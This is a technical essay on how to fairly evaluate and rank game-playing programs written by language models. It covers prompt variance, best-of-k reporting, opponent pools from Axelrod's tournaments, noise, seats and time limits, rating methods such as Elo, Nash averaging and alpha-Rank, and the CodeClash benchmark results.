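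If the claim is about one prompt, all the programs should come from that prompt. A claim about the model in general needs several prompts, preferably written by different people who haven't seen each other's versions. Suppose the average results of different prompts have standard deviation π. With *P* prompts, the model's average has an additional error of π/√*P*, and generating more programs from the same prompts doesn't reduce it. With 40 programs in total, ten prompts with four programs each are therefore better than two with 20 each. Every model should get the same prompts, so that a prompt that makes the game easier or harder for all of them affects both sides of the comparison. The wording can also change how cooperative the programs are, which matters for simulations of populations.

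### When to report the average program and when the best

The average program shows what a user can expect from a single request, and claims about a model's tendencies should also use the average. Someone who can generate several programs, test them and keep the strongest will care more about the best of *k* programs. Models can rank differently on the two measures. The middle column below shows the expected result of drawing three of a model's ten programs at random and keeping the one with the most wins.

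| Model | Average program | Best of three | Best of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 75.5 | 89.7 | 95.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.2 | 62.2 | 68.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 37.1 | 50.4 | 67.9 |
| DeepThink R1 | 34.8 | 56.9 | 79.4 |

DeepThink has the lowest average but the second-best program because its results vary so much, and it therefore gains more than the others from selecting the best of ten. The best-of-ten score is also very uncertain. DeepThink's 79.4 depends on one program, and its next best scored only 55.1.

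When a program either succeeds or fails, researchers can use two measures that Bjarnason and colleagues recommend. Pass@*k* is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and pass^*k* is the chance that all of them do. If *c* of *m* generated programs succeed, the estimates are

pass@*k* = 1 − C(*m* − *c*, *k*)/C(*m*, *k*)  and  pass^*k* = C(*c*, *k*)/C(*m*, *k*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. For example, six of GPT-5's ten programs finished above the fixed-bid baseline. The chance that at least one of three does so is 1 − 4/120, or 97%, but the chance that all three do is 20/120, or 17%. Publishing only the first figure would make GPT-5 look far more dependable than it was.

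Best-of-*k* results are only comparable if every generator gets the same *k* and the same selection method. The matches used to select a program should also be separate from those used to report its score, since a program can win the selection partly by luck or because it suits those opponents. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka similarly chose the best of three runs on one set of flights and scored it on another. Choosing the best of three raised the median score by 0.0081 over a single run, so three runs were enough to get a better program, though too few to rank the tools reliably.

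Before choosing, they also had to remove runs that broke the rules. Ten of the 312 runs had used data in forbidden ways, including the seven with the highest scores. In a game tournament, the equivalent might be a program that exploits a bug in the rule code. Such a program has little effect on an average over 50 programs, but picking the best of 50 is likely to select it.

Yang and colleagues report the best of five attempts when they compare models with human programmers. Each model climbed a ladder of human-written programs, from weakest to strongest, and could revise its code between rounds. GPT-5 Mini got furthest, beating the program ranked 57th of 58 in a robot combat game and 260th of 264 in Core War, where programs try to crash each other inside a simulated computer. A typical attempt would have ended lower on the ladder than these best attempts.

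A set of programs can look stronger still if the researcher counts an opponent as beaten when any program in the set beats it. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) tested Core War programs generated with GPT-4.1 Mini against 294 human-written ones. A single program written without any feedback beat 1.7% of them on average, while a set of eight collectively beat 22.1%. The researchers then used the model to evolve a specialist against each human program. Collectively, the specialists beat 89.1% and beat or tied 96.3%, but the average specialist beat or tied only 27.9%. The collective figures are useful to a player who knows the opponent and can choose a program to match, but the 27.9% is more relevant to someone who has to enter one program against unknown opponents.

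### LLM-written and human-written programs in 2026

The auction tournament used models from 2025, and its result is out of date as a general comparison of LLMs with human programmers. An OpenAI system came second in the open-ended optimisation division of the 2025 AtCoder World Tour Finals. In July 2026, OpenAI's system beat all the human finalists in that division by a wide margin, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026). It also solved all five problems in the exact algorithms division, including two that none of the 12 humans solved. The 2025 winner of the optimisation division guessed that people would need at least a few more days to match the system's 2026 optimisation score.

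Models can also write excellent game-playing programs when they have enough time. *Introducing the World's Strongest Sokoban Solver* (Healey, November 2026) describes a program for the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban that solves more levels than any other published solver on both standard test sets. Claude models wrote all the code over 14 days. Healey directed the project, and about 430 additional model instances did parts of the work.

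Neither case has an opponent that bids, bluffs or adapts during play, so neither directly tests the strategic part of the auction game. But route planning is an optimisation problem much like those at AtCoder, and student programs from 2020 probably wouldn't still take the top five places against current models. The size of the models' advantage with a single request is harder to predict, because the Sokoban solver is the product of two weeks of testing and revision, whereas most of the auction programs came from one request followed by bug fixes. A new comparison should give every model the same budget, include programs by expert humans as well as students, and report both the average result and the best result from a stated number of programs.

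## Choosing the opponents and the match conditions

Even a correct program has no score until it has opponents. If *s*(*i*, *j*) is the number of points agent *i* earns in a match against agent *j*, and *w*(*j*) is the number of times they meet, the agent's total is

*S*(*i*) = Σ *w*(*j*) × *s*(*i*, *j*),

summed over the opponent pool. The researcher decides who is in the pool, how often each opponent appears and under what conditions they play. Any of these choices can change the winner, and the evidence for this is best for the most famous tournaments of all.

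### Axelrod's first tournament

Entrants from economics, psychology, sociology, political science and mathematics submitted fourteen programs, and Axelrod added one that chose at random. Each program played 200 moves against every other and against a copy of itself, and the entrants knew the length in advance. Steady mutual cooperation earned each player 600 points a match. Anatol Rapoport's tit-for-tat won with an average of 504 points, and a program by Tideman and Chieruzzi came second with 500.

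*Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (Amnon Rapoport, Seale and Colman, 2015) re-examines Axelrod's full table of scores. The top eight programs were all "nice", meaning that they didn't defect first, at least until the last few moves. They each scored about 600 points against one another, so their order depended mostly on their scores against the other seven programs, especially two that Axelrod called kingmakers. Against one of these, Downing's program, tit-for-tat scored 597 points and Nydegger's nice program only 158.

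Downing's program finished tenth, but leaving it out of the published table changes the winner, even though the other programs play exactly as before. Nydegger's program then wins with an average of 509 points a match, ahead of tit-for-tat's 498, and Tideman and Chieruzzi's program falls from second place to sixth.

Rapoport and his co-authors instead changed the format, dividing the 15 programs into three groups of five in all 756,756 possible ways and having the group winners meet in a final. Tit-for-tat reached the final more often than any other program but won only 11.0% of these tournaments, compared with 30.0% for Tideman and Chieruzzi's program and 24.8% for one by Stein and Rapoport.

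This is weaker evidence against tit-for-tat than it looks. Stein and Rapoport's program earned 600 points against tit-for-tat, which earned 595. Those are the scores that result if a program cooperates for 198 moves and then defects twice. In a round robin of only the eight nice programs, Stein and Rapoport's came first and tit-for-tat tied for last, but the table shows them only four points apart, at 4,794 and 4,790. The results of finals between nice programs therefore depended largely on which programs exploited the known last move.

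Rankings also depend on how success is measured. Tit-for-tat can never outscore its opponent in a match, so it came last when the programs were ranked by matches won. Across all 15 programs, Rapoport and colleagues found no significant correlation between the rankings by points and by wins.

### The second tournament and larger pools

The 62 entrants to Axelrod's second tournament had read his analysis of the first but, unlike entrants to the first, did not know how long a match would last. Axelrod drew five match lengths at random before the tournament and used the same five for every pair. His report lists only four, but Knight and colleagues worked out the fifth from the average, making the full set 63, 77, 151, 156 and 308 moves.

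Tit-for-tat won again, partly by luck. In the 25,000 reruns by Knight and colleagues, it won 63% of the time and a program by Otto Borufsen won 31%. Borufsen's program behaves much like tit-for-tat but tries to break out of cycles of retaliation. Every 25 moves, it also checks whether the opponent seems random or hostile, and defects if so.

The field suited both programs. Many entrants had designed programs to resemble tit-for-tat or cooperate with it, and the average cooperation rate in the reruns was 75%. To see how much this mattered, Knight and colleagues added 209 strategies from the modern Axelrod library. They ran one large tournament in which every pair of strategies played its match many times, then recombined the scores into 78.8 million smaller tournaments, each containing the original field and one to four of the added strategies.

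| Strategies added to the original 63 | Tournaments won by tit-for-tat | Tournaments won by Borufsen's program |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 15% |
| 2 | 72% | 27% |
| 3 | 61% | 37% |
| 4 | 75% | 22% |

When only a few newcomers are added, they rarely beat either program. But when all 209 took part, the best original entry, Borufsen's, came 16th. Tit-for-tat's success is robust when most of its opponents come from Axelrod's field, but it doesn't extend much beyond such fields.

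Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024) ran the broadest test, in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*. They drew about 11,400 random pools of 3 to 195 strategies and ran each pool under four sets of conditions, with and without noise and with fixed or random match lengths. No strategy did well under all four. In an earlier version of the study, *A meta analysis of tournaments and an evaluation of performance* (Glynatsi and Knight, 2020), tit-for-tat's median position was about a third of the way down the ranking in fixed-length matches without noise.

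Ten of the top 15 strategies in that setting came from automated training against strategies in the same library, so they had practised on many of the opponents they were later tested against. The same problem arises when a language model revises its program after seeing results against the tournament pool.

### Sixty entries from one team

An anniversary Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma tournament in 2004 let people submit more than one program. A team from the University of Southampton submitted 60 of the 223 entries and took the top three places. *Coordinating team players within a noisy Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma tournament* (Rogers, Dash and colleagues, 2007) describes the method. Each program opened with an agreed sequence of moves so that the team's programs could recognise one another. Most of them then helped a few others, which *Collective Strategies with a Master-slave Mechanism Dominate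 in Spatial Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2018) calls "masters", to score as many points as possible.

A helper that cooperates while its master defects gives the master 5 points per move, 2 more than mutual cooperation would. With 59 helpers among 222 opponents, this could raise the master's average by up to 0.53 points per move, before subtracting the points lost to the opening signal and to mistakes caused by noise. The gap between first and twelfth place in the reruns of Axelrod's second tournament was only 0.09 points, so a team that controls about a quarter of the pool could win without a better strategy.

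Programs can also come to recognize each other without anyone planning it. *Evolution reinforces cooperation with the emergence of self-recognition mechanisms* (Knight, Harper and colleagues, 2018) describes how some strategies developed such handshakes through simulated evolution. Programs written by the same language model could similarly benefit from playing each other if they share an unusual opening. To check for this, a researcher can recalculate each generator's score without the matches between its own programs. If one generator's score drops much more than the others', the next step is to look at its programs' opening moves.

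### How three copies change the winner in GAMA

Mensfelt and colleagues ran their own version of Axelrod's tournament with tit-for-tat and the five strategies from their coding test. Each played ten rounds against every strategy, including itself. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, always-defect beat best-response, which loses points by cooperating in the first round.

The table gives the expected totals with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. They come from working through every match by hand, not from the GAMA paper. The last column shows the effect of adding three more copies of tit-for-tat to the pool.

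| Strategy | Total in the pool of six | Points from each extra tit-for-tat | Total with three extra copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 168 | 14 | 210 |
| Best response | 157.5 | 16 | 205.5 |
| Random | 124.5 | 24.25 | 197.25 |
| Tit-for-tat | 122.75 | 30 | **212.75** |
| Anti-tit-for-tat | 119.75 | 26 | 197.75 |
| Always cooperate | 81 | 30 | 171 |

Tit-for-tat goes from fourth place to first. In the original pool, always defect earns 130 of its 168 points from three opponents that don't punish it: always cooperate, random and anti-tit-for-tat, which answers every defection with cooperation. Each new tit-for-tat gives always defect only 14 points but gives another tit-for-tat 30. After *k* additions, tit-for-tat is ahead of always defect if

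122.75 + 30*k* > 168 + 14*k*,

which first happens at *k* = 3. Three extra copies of always cooperate would have the opposite effect, and increase always defect's lead over tit-for-tat from 45 points to 105.

The new lead in expected points is small. Always defect's score against the random program has a standard deviation of 6.3 points, so chance could easily reverse the order in a single tournament. The lead also depends on counting self-matches. Without them, always defect would win the enlarged pool by 200 points to 182.75, and it would take five extra copies to put tit-for-tat ahead.

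A model can write many programs that are nearly or exactly the same, as Claude Sonnet 4 did in the revision experiment described earlier. If a model often writes tit-for-tat, asking it for more programs makes the pool more favorable to tit-for-tat, and the ranking then partly reflects how often the model wrote it.

Programs with different code can affect the ranking in the same way. Grim trigger, for example, also earns 30 points with tit-for-tat, and always defect earns only 14 against it. If three copies of grim trigger join the original six programs instead, tit-for-tat still overtakes always defect by the same margin, although grim trigger wins with an expected 236 points. Removing programs with identical text would therefore leave much of the problem in place.

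### Match length and what agents know about it

Match length can change a ranking even when no agent knows the length. In the GAMA pool with two extra copies of tit-for-tat, always defect leads 196 points to 182.75 after ten rounds. Over 200 rounds, tit-for-tat leads about 3,699 to 3,616, because always defect gains from exploiting tit-for-tat only once per match, while agents that cooperate with each other gain in every round.

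Agents that know how long a match will last have an incentive to defect at the end, as Stein and Rapoport's program did. In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, matches lasted either a known 50 rounds or an unknown number, with a 5% chance of stopping after each round. The second kind lasts only 20 rounds on average, so a difference between the two could come from the length or from knowing it. A cleaner test runs the same set of match lengths twice and tells the agents the length in only one of the runs. When agents aren't supposed to know the length, the researcher can stop the same match at different points and check that the moves up to each point stay the same.

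If matches end at random, the chance of stopping after each move also needs to be realistic. Glynatsi and Knight first drew this chance from between 0 and 1, and the strategy that always defects was among the top strategies. In half of these tournaments the chance was above one half, so another round was too unlikely for even the threat of permanent retaliation to deter defection. When they kept only tournaments with a chance below 0.1, trained and retaliating strategies ranked at the top instead.

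### Noise

In a noisy match, a program sometimes plays the opposite of the move it chose. This is particularly bad for tit-for-tat. If one of two cooperating copies defects by mistake, the other retaliates, and they take turns defecting until another mistake changes the pattern. In a long match, each copy averages 2.25 points per round at any error rate above zero and below one, the same as two random players.

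Short matches can hide this weakness. At 1% noise, two agents have an 82% chance of playing ten rounds without a mistake, but only a 5% chance of playing 151. When Knight and colleagues added 1% noise to Axelrod's second tournament, Borufsen's program dropped to tenth place and still finished above tit-for-tat. They point out that the comparison is a little unfair, because the entrants might have written more forgiving programs if they had known about the noise. A generator's prompt should therefore describe any noise.

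A sensible test is to run the tournament at 0%, 1% and 5% noise, with enough repetitions to average out the random errors. The rules should also state whether an agent is shown the move it chose or the one that took effect. A program that records only the moves it chose can treat justified retaliation as an unprovoked attack.

### Seats and the first move

Moving first can be an advantage, and in some games the players also have different payoffs. In Matching Pennies, an agent that plays the best response to its opponent's last move should copy that move in the first seat (tit-for-tat) and reverse it in the second (anti-tit-for-tat). A test in one seat therefore doesn't check the code for the other.

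Suppose two equally good agents play a game in which the first player wins 60% of the time. If one of them moves first in 70 of 100 matches, it will win 54 on average. Playing more matches with the same imbalance would make this false lead look more convincing. The usual solution is for every pair to play once in each seat, as in the 2014 World Chess Championship Candidates Tournament. In card games, the second match should also deal each seat the same cards as the first. Publishing results by seat shows whether an agent is strong in only one seat.

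### Time limits

A time limit can favour agents that follow simple rules over those that search many moves ahead. It also makes results depend on the computer's speed. An agent that needs 40 seconds for a decision on an idle machine meets a 45-second limit, but will exceed it if other matches slow the machine by a fifth. Running matches in parallel can therefore cause defeats that wouldn't occur if the matches ran one at a time.

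The researcher can measure the agents' decision times in a pilot, then repeat some matches with half and twice the time limit. If the ranking changes, the result applies only to the time limit and hardware used. For search programs, a limit on the number of positions examined is easier to reproduce than a limit in seconds, but it does not account for how efficient the code is.

### Access to code and tournament software

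An agent that can read its opponent's code may recognise a copy of itself or predict the next move, so it is playing a different game from one that sees only past moves. Even if the rules forbid reading the code, an agent may be able to do so when both agents run in the same process. One way to check is to rewrite an opponent's code without changing how it plays. If the agent's moves change, it is responding to something other than the opponent's moves.

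The tournament software can also reveal information to players, such as the length of a match. Two strategies in the Axelrod library, BackStabber and DoubleCrosser, look up the number of rounds and defect in the last two. Both ranked among the top 15 in matches of fixed length, and Glynatsi and colleagues describe them as "cheaters". *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* excluded such programs from its tournament. Under its rules, players can't know the length of a match, carry anything over from earlier matches, observe other matches, identify an opponent by a label, or inspect or manipulate an opponent.

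Researchers can test for violations of each rule by renaming the opponents, changing the order of the matches and starting every agent afresh, while keeping the random numbers for each match the same. None of these changes should affect an agent's moves. Running agents in separate processes and passing them only the information that the rules allow prevents most violations.

### A procedure for choosing the pool

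The choice of opponents depends on the claim being tested. A tournament to find the best program for a market full of simple bidding rules should contain mostly simple bidding rules, while a claim about general strength needs a much more varied pool. Before the first scored match, the researcher should write down the opponents, their weights and the match conditions, including whether an agent's matches against itself count. Any later change belongs in a separate analysis, because researchers can too easily find a reason to drop an opponent that lowers the score of the agent they favour.

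The pool should include simple baselines such as always cooperate, always defect, random and tit-for-tat. They take little compute to run, and a low score against them is easy to understand. The pool also needs strong agents written by people, because without them we can't tell whether any of the generated agents are good by outside standards. For the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Axelrod library has both kinds, as well as the trained strategies. Borufsen's program is a good choice if noise or varied opponents matter.

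Organisers should hold some opponents back for the final ranking. If there are 30, the generator might receive results against 20 while it revises its programs, and the final ranking could use the other ten. Famous strategies are poor choices for the held-back group because a language model has probably learned about them in training, much as the entrants to Axelrod's second tournament had read about the first. New programs by people who haven't seen the generated agents are better. A large drop in rank against the held-back group suggests that an agent has adapted to the opponents used during revision.

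The next step is to find duplicates. Programs with different names can be the same, as Glynatsi and Knight discovered about two of their strategies, EasyGo and Fool Me Forever, only after collecting their data. The researcher can compare programs by their moves after the same histories, using many repetitions for those that choose at random. The researcher can then either keep one program from each group of *m* duplicates or keep all of them with a weight of 1/*m* each. Giving each of the four tit-for-tats in the enlarged GAMA pool a weight of one quarter restores the original totals, with always defect first. Some rating methods also reduce the influence of duplicates. But if the aim is to predict what happens among programs as a model actually writes them, the researcher should keep the duplicates at full weight, because the result depends on how often the model writes each program.

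Finally, the researcher recalculates the ranking for altered pools. An ordinary round robin needs no new matches for this, because the researcher can add up the existing scores for each pair again for any pool, as Knight and colleagues did 78.8 million times. Useful variations leave out one opponent, leave out all the programs from one generator, or draw a random half of the pool. The published result should give the share of pools in which each agent finishes first. Leaving out opponents one at a time isn't enough. In the original GAMA pool, always defect keeps its lead whichever of the other five strategies is missing, but loses it to tit-for-tat when the proportions of the strategies change, so the test also has to vary the proportions.

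## Turning match results into a ranking with its uncertainty

A tournament produces a table of results for every pair of agents, and a ranking reduces each agent's row to a single number. Every method of doing this loses some of the information in the table, so two researchers can rank the same agents differently from the same matches without either making a mistake.

### Four ways to score the same matches

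The average score is an agent's total points divided by its number of matches. Ranking agents by this average makes sense only if a point is worth the same in every match, which is true within one Prisoner's Dilemma tournament but not across games. If poker scores are in thousands of chips and a checkers win is worth one point, the average depends almost entirely on the poker results.

The win rate avoids this problem because it counts only results:

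win rate = (wins + ½ × draws) / matches.

Win rate ignores how many points each side earned. In the campaign game with one always-attack program and two copies of tit-for-tat, always attack wins both of its matches, so its win rate is 100% while tit-for-tat's is 25%. Yet always attack has the lowest total, with 28 points against 39 for each copy of tit-for-tat. Ratings fitted to wins have the same problem, so a ranking for the Prisoner's Dilemma should normally use points.

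Elo ratings turn wins into predictions. If agents *i* and *j* have ratings *R*ᵢ and *R*ⱼ, the predicted chance that *i* wins is

*p*ᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*ⱼ − *R*ᵢ)/400)).

A lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. An agent that beats another in 75 of 100 matches has odds of 3 to 1, which corresponds to a lead of 191 points. Chess organisers update ratings after each game, so the result depends on the order of the games. This makes sense for people, who improve, but a finished program doesn't change. Researchers can instead fit all the ratings at once by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the ratings that make the observed results most probable. If *w*ᵢⱼ is the number of times *i* beat *j*, they maximise

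Σ *w*ᵢⱼ log *p*ᵢⱼ,

summed over every ordered pair. Statisticians call this the Bradley-Terry model.

*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) proves that when Elo ratings best fit the results, each agent's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. If all pairs meet equally often, Elo therefore gives the same order as the win rate. Elo is more useful when agents have faced different opponents, or when someone wants to predict a particular match. It assumes that odds multiply, so if A's odds of beating B are 2 to 1 and B's odds of beating C are 3 to 1, A's odds of beating C must be 6 to 1. An agent that never loses has no finite rating unless the researcher adds a small penalty for extreme values.

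TrueSkill also works for matches with more than two players. It describes each agent's skill by a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and assumes that performance in a match is skill plus random noise with standard deviation β. The chance that *i* finishes ahead of *j* is

Φ((μᵢ − μⱼ)/*c*), where *c* = √(2β² + σᵢ² + σⱼ²)

and Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve below *x*. In a two-player match without draws, the winner's mean rises by (σᵢ²/*c*) × φ(*t*)/Φ(*t*), where *t* = (μᵢ − μⱼ)/*c* and φ is the height of the curve. The change is larger after a surprising result and for an agent whose skill is still uncertain. TrueSkill still gives each agent only one skill, and it assumes that the players' noise is independent, which may fail if several players attack the leader together.

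### Rock, paper and two scissors

Suppose one program always plays rock, another always plays paper, and a third always plays scissors. Each wins one match and loses one, so they all have a win rate of 50% and the same Elo rating. Elo then predicts even odds in every pairing, although the real chance of winning is always 0% or 100%.

If we add a second scissors program without changing the others, rock beats both scissors programs and loses to paper, so it moves into first place with two wins in three. Paper now loses twice. The table shows how the methods rate these four programs, with the Elo average set at 1200. The next two subsections explain the methods in the last two columns.

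| Program | Win rate | Fitted Elo | Nash average | α-Rank share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 67% | 1292 | 0 | 40% |
| Each scissors | 50% | 1200 | 0 | 20% |
| Paper | 33% | 1108 | 0 | 20% |

The Elo ratings give rock a 74% chance of beating paper, which in fact wins every time.

Real programs can form cycles too. Balduzzi and colleagues examined one among three Go programs: Zen and two versions of AlphaGo, one using a value network and the other a policy network. The value version beat the policy version 70% of the time, the policy version always beat Zen, and Zen beat the value version 60% of the time. Elo predicted the wrong favourite in two of these three pairings. They then gave each program two extra numbers, *a* and *b*, and added *a*ᵢ*b*ⱼ − *b*ᵢ*a*ⱼ to the rating difference between programs *i* and *j*. This extension, multidimensional Elo, predicted all three favourites correctly.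 But people can still manipulate its ratings by adding copies of agents, as *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) points out.

A researcher can test whether ordinary Elo fits by checking every group of three agents. If it does, the true win probabilities satisfy

log(*p*ᵢⱼ/*p*ⱼᵢ) + log(*p*ⱼₖ/*p*ₖⱼ) + log(*p*ₖᵢ/*p*ᵢₖ) = 0.

For example, if A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that A beats C 69% of the time. If A beats C only 50% of the time, the log-odds of A beating B, B beating C and C beating A sum to 0.81 instead of 0. With ten matches per pair, this sum has a standard error of about 1.1, so 0.81 could easily be chance. With 100 matches per pair, the standard error is 0.35, and the misfit is probably real.

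A sum other than zero doesn't always mean a cycle. If A beat C 95% of the time, Elo's predictions would be wrong but A would still be the best of the three. The three agents can be ranked in order unless they form a cycle, in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A.

### Nash averaging

Balduzzi and colleagues proposed Nash averaging so that duplicate agents would not affect a ranking. They treat the results table as a new game in which two imaginary players each pick an agent or a random mix of agents. A player's payoff is the log-odds that its agent beats the other's. Researchers call this a meta-game because its moves are whole programs, and they call the study of such games empirical game-theoretic analysis. The method finds a mix that no other mix can beat on average, and if there are several, it chooses the most even one. An agent's rating is its average log-odds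 against that mix.

Certain wins would have infinite log-odds, so suppose that rock, paper and scissors each win 99% of their games against the program they beat, which gives log-odds of 4.6. With one program of each kind, the unbeatable mix is one third of each. If a second scissors joins, each scissors gets one sixth of the mix. Paper then contributes −4.6/3 to rock's rating and the two scissors together contribute +4.6/3, so the rating stays at zero. The other programs' ratings are also zero, so all four correctly tie.

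A tiny change in one win rate can change the method's ratings abruptly. Using the numbers from the paper's own demonstration, suppose A beats B 82% of the time and B beats C 82% of the time. If C beats A 50.1% of the time, the three agents form a cycle and all get a rating of zero. If A beats C 50.1% of the time, the mix consists entirely of A. C's rating stays near zero, but B's falls to −1.5, so B ranks below C despite beating it 82% of the time. Even with 1,000 matches between A and C, the standard error of their win rate is 1.6 percentage points, so chance would decide which ranking the researcher publishes.

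More generally, if one agent is favoured against every other, Nash averaging rates all agents only by their results against that one. With eight agents, 21 of the 28 pairings would then have no effect on the ratings. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* similarly objects that an evaluation may end up depending on only a few tasks. Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that the method is adversarial and takes control away from the user, who may have good reasons to want different weights.

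Nash averaging also needs a table in which one side's gain is the other's loss, which is true of wins but not of points in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Earlier extensions to such games, and to games with more than two players, did not guarantee that duplicates would have no effect. *Deviation Ratings* (2025) offers a more general method that keeps this guarantee.

### α-Rank

Omidshafiei, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2019), in *α-Rank*, took a different approach to cycles. They imagine a population of *m* players who all use the same agent, until one player switches to another agent chosen at random. The newcomer either spreads through the whole population or dies out before the next switch. If its payoff is higher than the established agent's by Δ, its chance of taking over is

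(1 − e^(−αΔ)) / (1 − e^(−*m*αΔ)),

or 1/*m* if the payoffs are equal. The parameter α sets how strongly payoffs affect survival. Repeating the process many times gives the share of time that the population spends with each agent, and the agents are ranked by that share.

α-Rank gives rock, paper and scissors one third each. If a second scissors is added, only paper can take over a population of rock, but either scissors can take over a population of paper, so the population leaves paper twice as quickly as it leaves rock. Solving the equations for strong selection gives 40% to rock and 20% each to paper and the two scissors. α-Rank can therefore handle strategies that beat each other in a cycle, but adding a duplicate still changes the shares it assigns.

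Like Nash averaging, it can also change abruptly after a small change in results. In the example with A, B and C, strong selection (a high α) gives each agent one third if C is barely ahead of A, but gives A the entire share if A is barely ahead of C. A lower α makes the change smoother, but then the shares depend on the value of α. *OpenSpiel* (2019), which describes the game library of that name, recommends a sufficiently high α because the theory behind the ranking requires it.

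The choice between the one-population and two-population versions of α-Rank matters even more for the Prisoner's Dilemma. With one population, a newcomer and an established agent play each other and compare payoffs. In the ten-week campaign game, always attack earns 14 points against tit-for-tat's 9, so always attack takes over. With two populations that play only each other, an always-attack newcomer facing tit-for-tat still earns 14 points, but the tit-for-tat agents in its own population earn 30, so the newcomer dies out. Under strong selection, the one-population version therefore ranks always attack first, while the two-population version ranks tit-for-tat first. A paper that reports an α-Rank result for such a game needs to state which version it used.

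Unlike ordinary Elo, α-Rank works for games with many players and unequal roles. *Ranking Joint Policies in Dynamic Games using Evolutionary Dynamics* (2025) uses it to rank combinations of policies. But the calculation covers every assignment of agents to seats, so eight agents and six seats produce 262,144 states. *α^α-Rank* (2019) uses stochastic optimisation to make larger cases practical.

Both methods are useful as checks on a simpler ranking, but neither can safely replace the results table. For example, if Nash averaging and the win rate rank different agents first, the researcher should look for duplicate agents or a cycle.

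### CodeClash's eight models and six arenas

CodeClash is the most thorough attempt to rate programs written by language models. Yang and colleagues first posted it in November 2025, and the machine-learning conference ICML accepted it for 2026. Its six games, which they call arenas, are BattleSnake, where snakes try to outlive each other on a grid; Core War; Halite, a contest for territory; no-limit Texas hold'em poker; RoboCode, with tanks; and RobotRumble, with teams of robots.

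Each pair of models played ten tournaments in each arena, or 1,680 tournaments and 25,200 rounds in all. Before each round, a model could issue up to 30 commands while revising its code. It remembered nothing from earlier rounds except what it had written in its files, and it couldn't see its opponent's code. The programs then played each other, usually about 1,000 times, to decide the round. The model that won more of the 15 rounds won the tournament, with ties going to the winner of the last decisive round. The researchers fitted Elo ratings to tournament wins by maximum likelihood:

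| Model | Overall | Poker | Halite | Core War | RobotRumble | RoboCode | BattleSnake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1389 ± 18 | 1248 | 1408 | 1641 | 1423 | 1361 | 1470 |
| GPT-5 | 1360 ± 17 | 1599 | 1522 | 1199 | 1293 | 1409 | 1339 |
| o3 | 1343 ± 17 | 1277 | 1576 | 1348 | 1309 | 1338 | 1357 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1223 ± 16 | 1233 | 1111 | 1339 | 1361 | 1033 | 1253 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 1200 ± 16 | 1429 | 1185 | 926 | 1092 | 1217 | 1369 |
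| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1125 ± 16 | 978 | 1186 | 1043 | 1044 | 1315 | 1115 |
| Grok Code Fast | 1004 ± 18 | 886 | 824 | 1170 | 1016 | 1033 | 833 |
| Qwen3 Coder | 952 ± 20 | 945 | 784 | 929 | 1057 | 890 | 860 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5's overall rating of 1389, against GPT-5's 1360, implies a 54% chance of winning a tournament between them. Its chance is only 12% in poker, where the ratings are 1248 and 1599, but 93% in Core War. The overall figure combines the six arenas and is a poor prediction for most of them.

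Yang and colleagues also ran 20 Core War tournaments with six models playing at once, and rated the models with TrueSkill. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a mean rating of 28.4 and o3 had 27.1. With TrueSkill's usual noise setting, these ratings give Claude a 58% chance of finishing ahead of o3. The order was similar to the two-player ranking, except that Grok Code Fast moved above GPT-5. The winner changed from one round to the next 48% of the time, compared with 18% with two players.

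On the ladders of human-written programs described earlier, four models finished in nearly the reverse of their order in the main ranking, although the paper calls the ladder results broadly consistent with it. To advance past each opponent, a model had to win most of seven rounds, including the last. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest rating in both RobotRumble and Core War, but it reached only rank 43 of 58 on the RobotRumble ladder and 205 of 264 on the Core War ladder. GPT-5 reached 51 and 201, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 54 and 233, and GPT-5 Mini got furthest on both. The order may differ because each model's ladder score comes only from its best attempt. Another possible reason is that most attempts ended when a model lost the final round against an opponent, so one bad revision could stop a strong model.

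These results are also for old models. A copy of the CodeClash leaderboard lists the same eight models, none released in 2026, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 1385 and GPT-5 at 1366.

### What the error estimates include

Yang and colleagues used a bootstrap to test how stable the ranking was. 1,000 times, they drew 1,680 tournaments at random from the original 1,680, so that some appeared several times and others not at all, and fitted the ratings again. On average, more than 98% of the pairs of models kept their order from the published ranking.

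The 98.3% agreement is less conclusive than it sounds, because most pairs, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3 Coder, are too far apart ever to change places, and they raise the average. Eight models form 28 pairs, so about one pair changes places in every two resamples. First place was less secure, with the top model staying the same in 90% of the resamples and in 84% of simulations from the fitted ratings.

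Resampling tournaments was a good choice because the rounds within a tournament aren't independent. The models keep revising the same code, and many tournaments are very one-sided. Treating all 25,200 rounds as independent would have made the errors look almost four times smaller. Resampling tournaments also suits other contests with revisions, such as LLM Skirmish, where models rewrite their battle scripts over five rounds. In CodeClash, models also write new programs for each tournament, so the bootstrap covers the variation between programs from the same prompt as well as luck in the matches.

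The published error of 18 points doesn't cover the choice of arenas, which matters much more here. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is ahead of GPT-5 in three arenas and behind in the other three. Its average lead is 32 points, with a standard deviation of 269 between arenas and therefore a standard error of 110. Resampling the six arenas instead of the tournaments would leave Claude ahead only about 62% of the time. The published error is therefore suitable for claims about these six games, but far too small for claims about programming contests in general. Larger differences are safer, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5's lead over Qwen3 Coder, which is at least 300 points in every arena.

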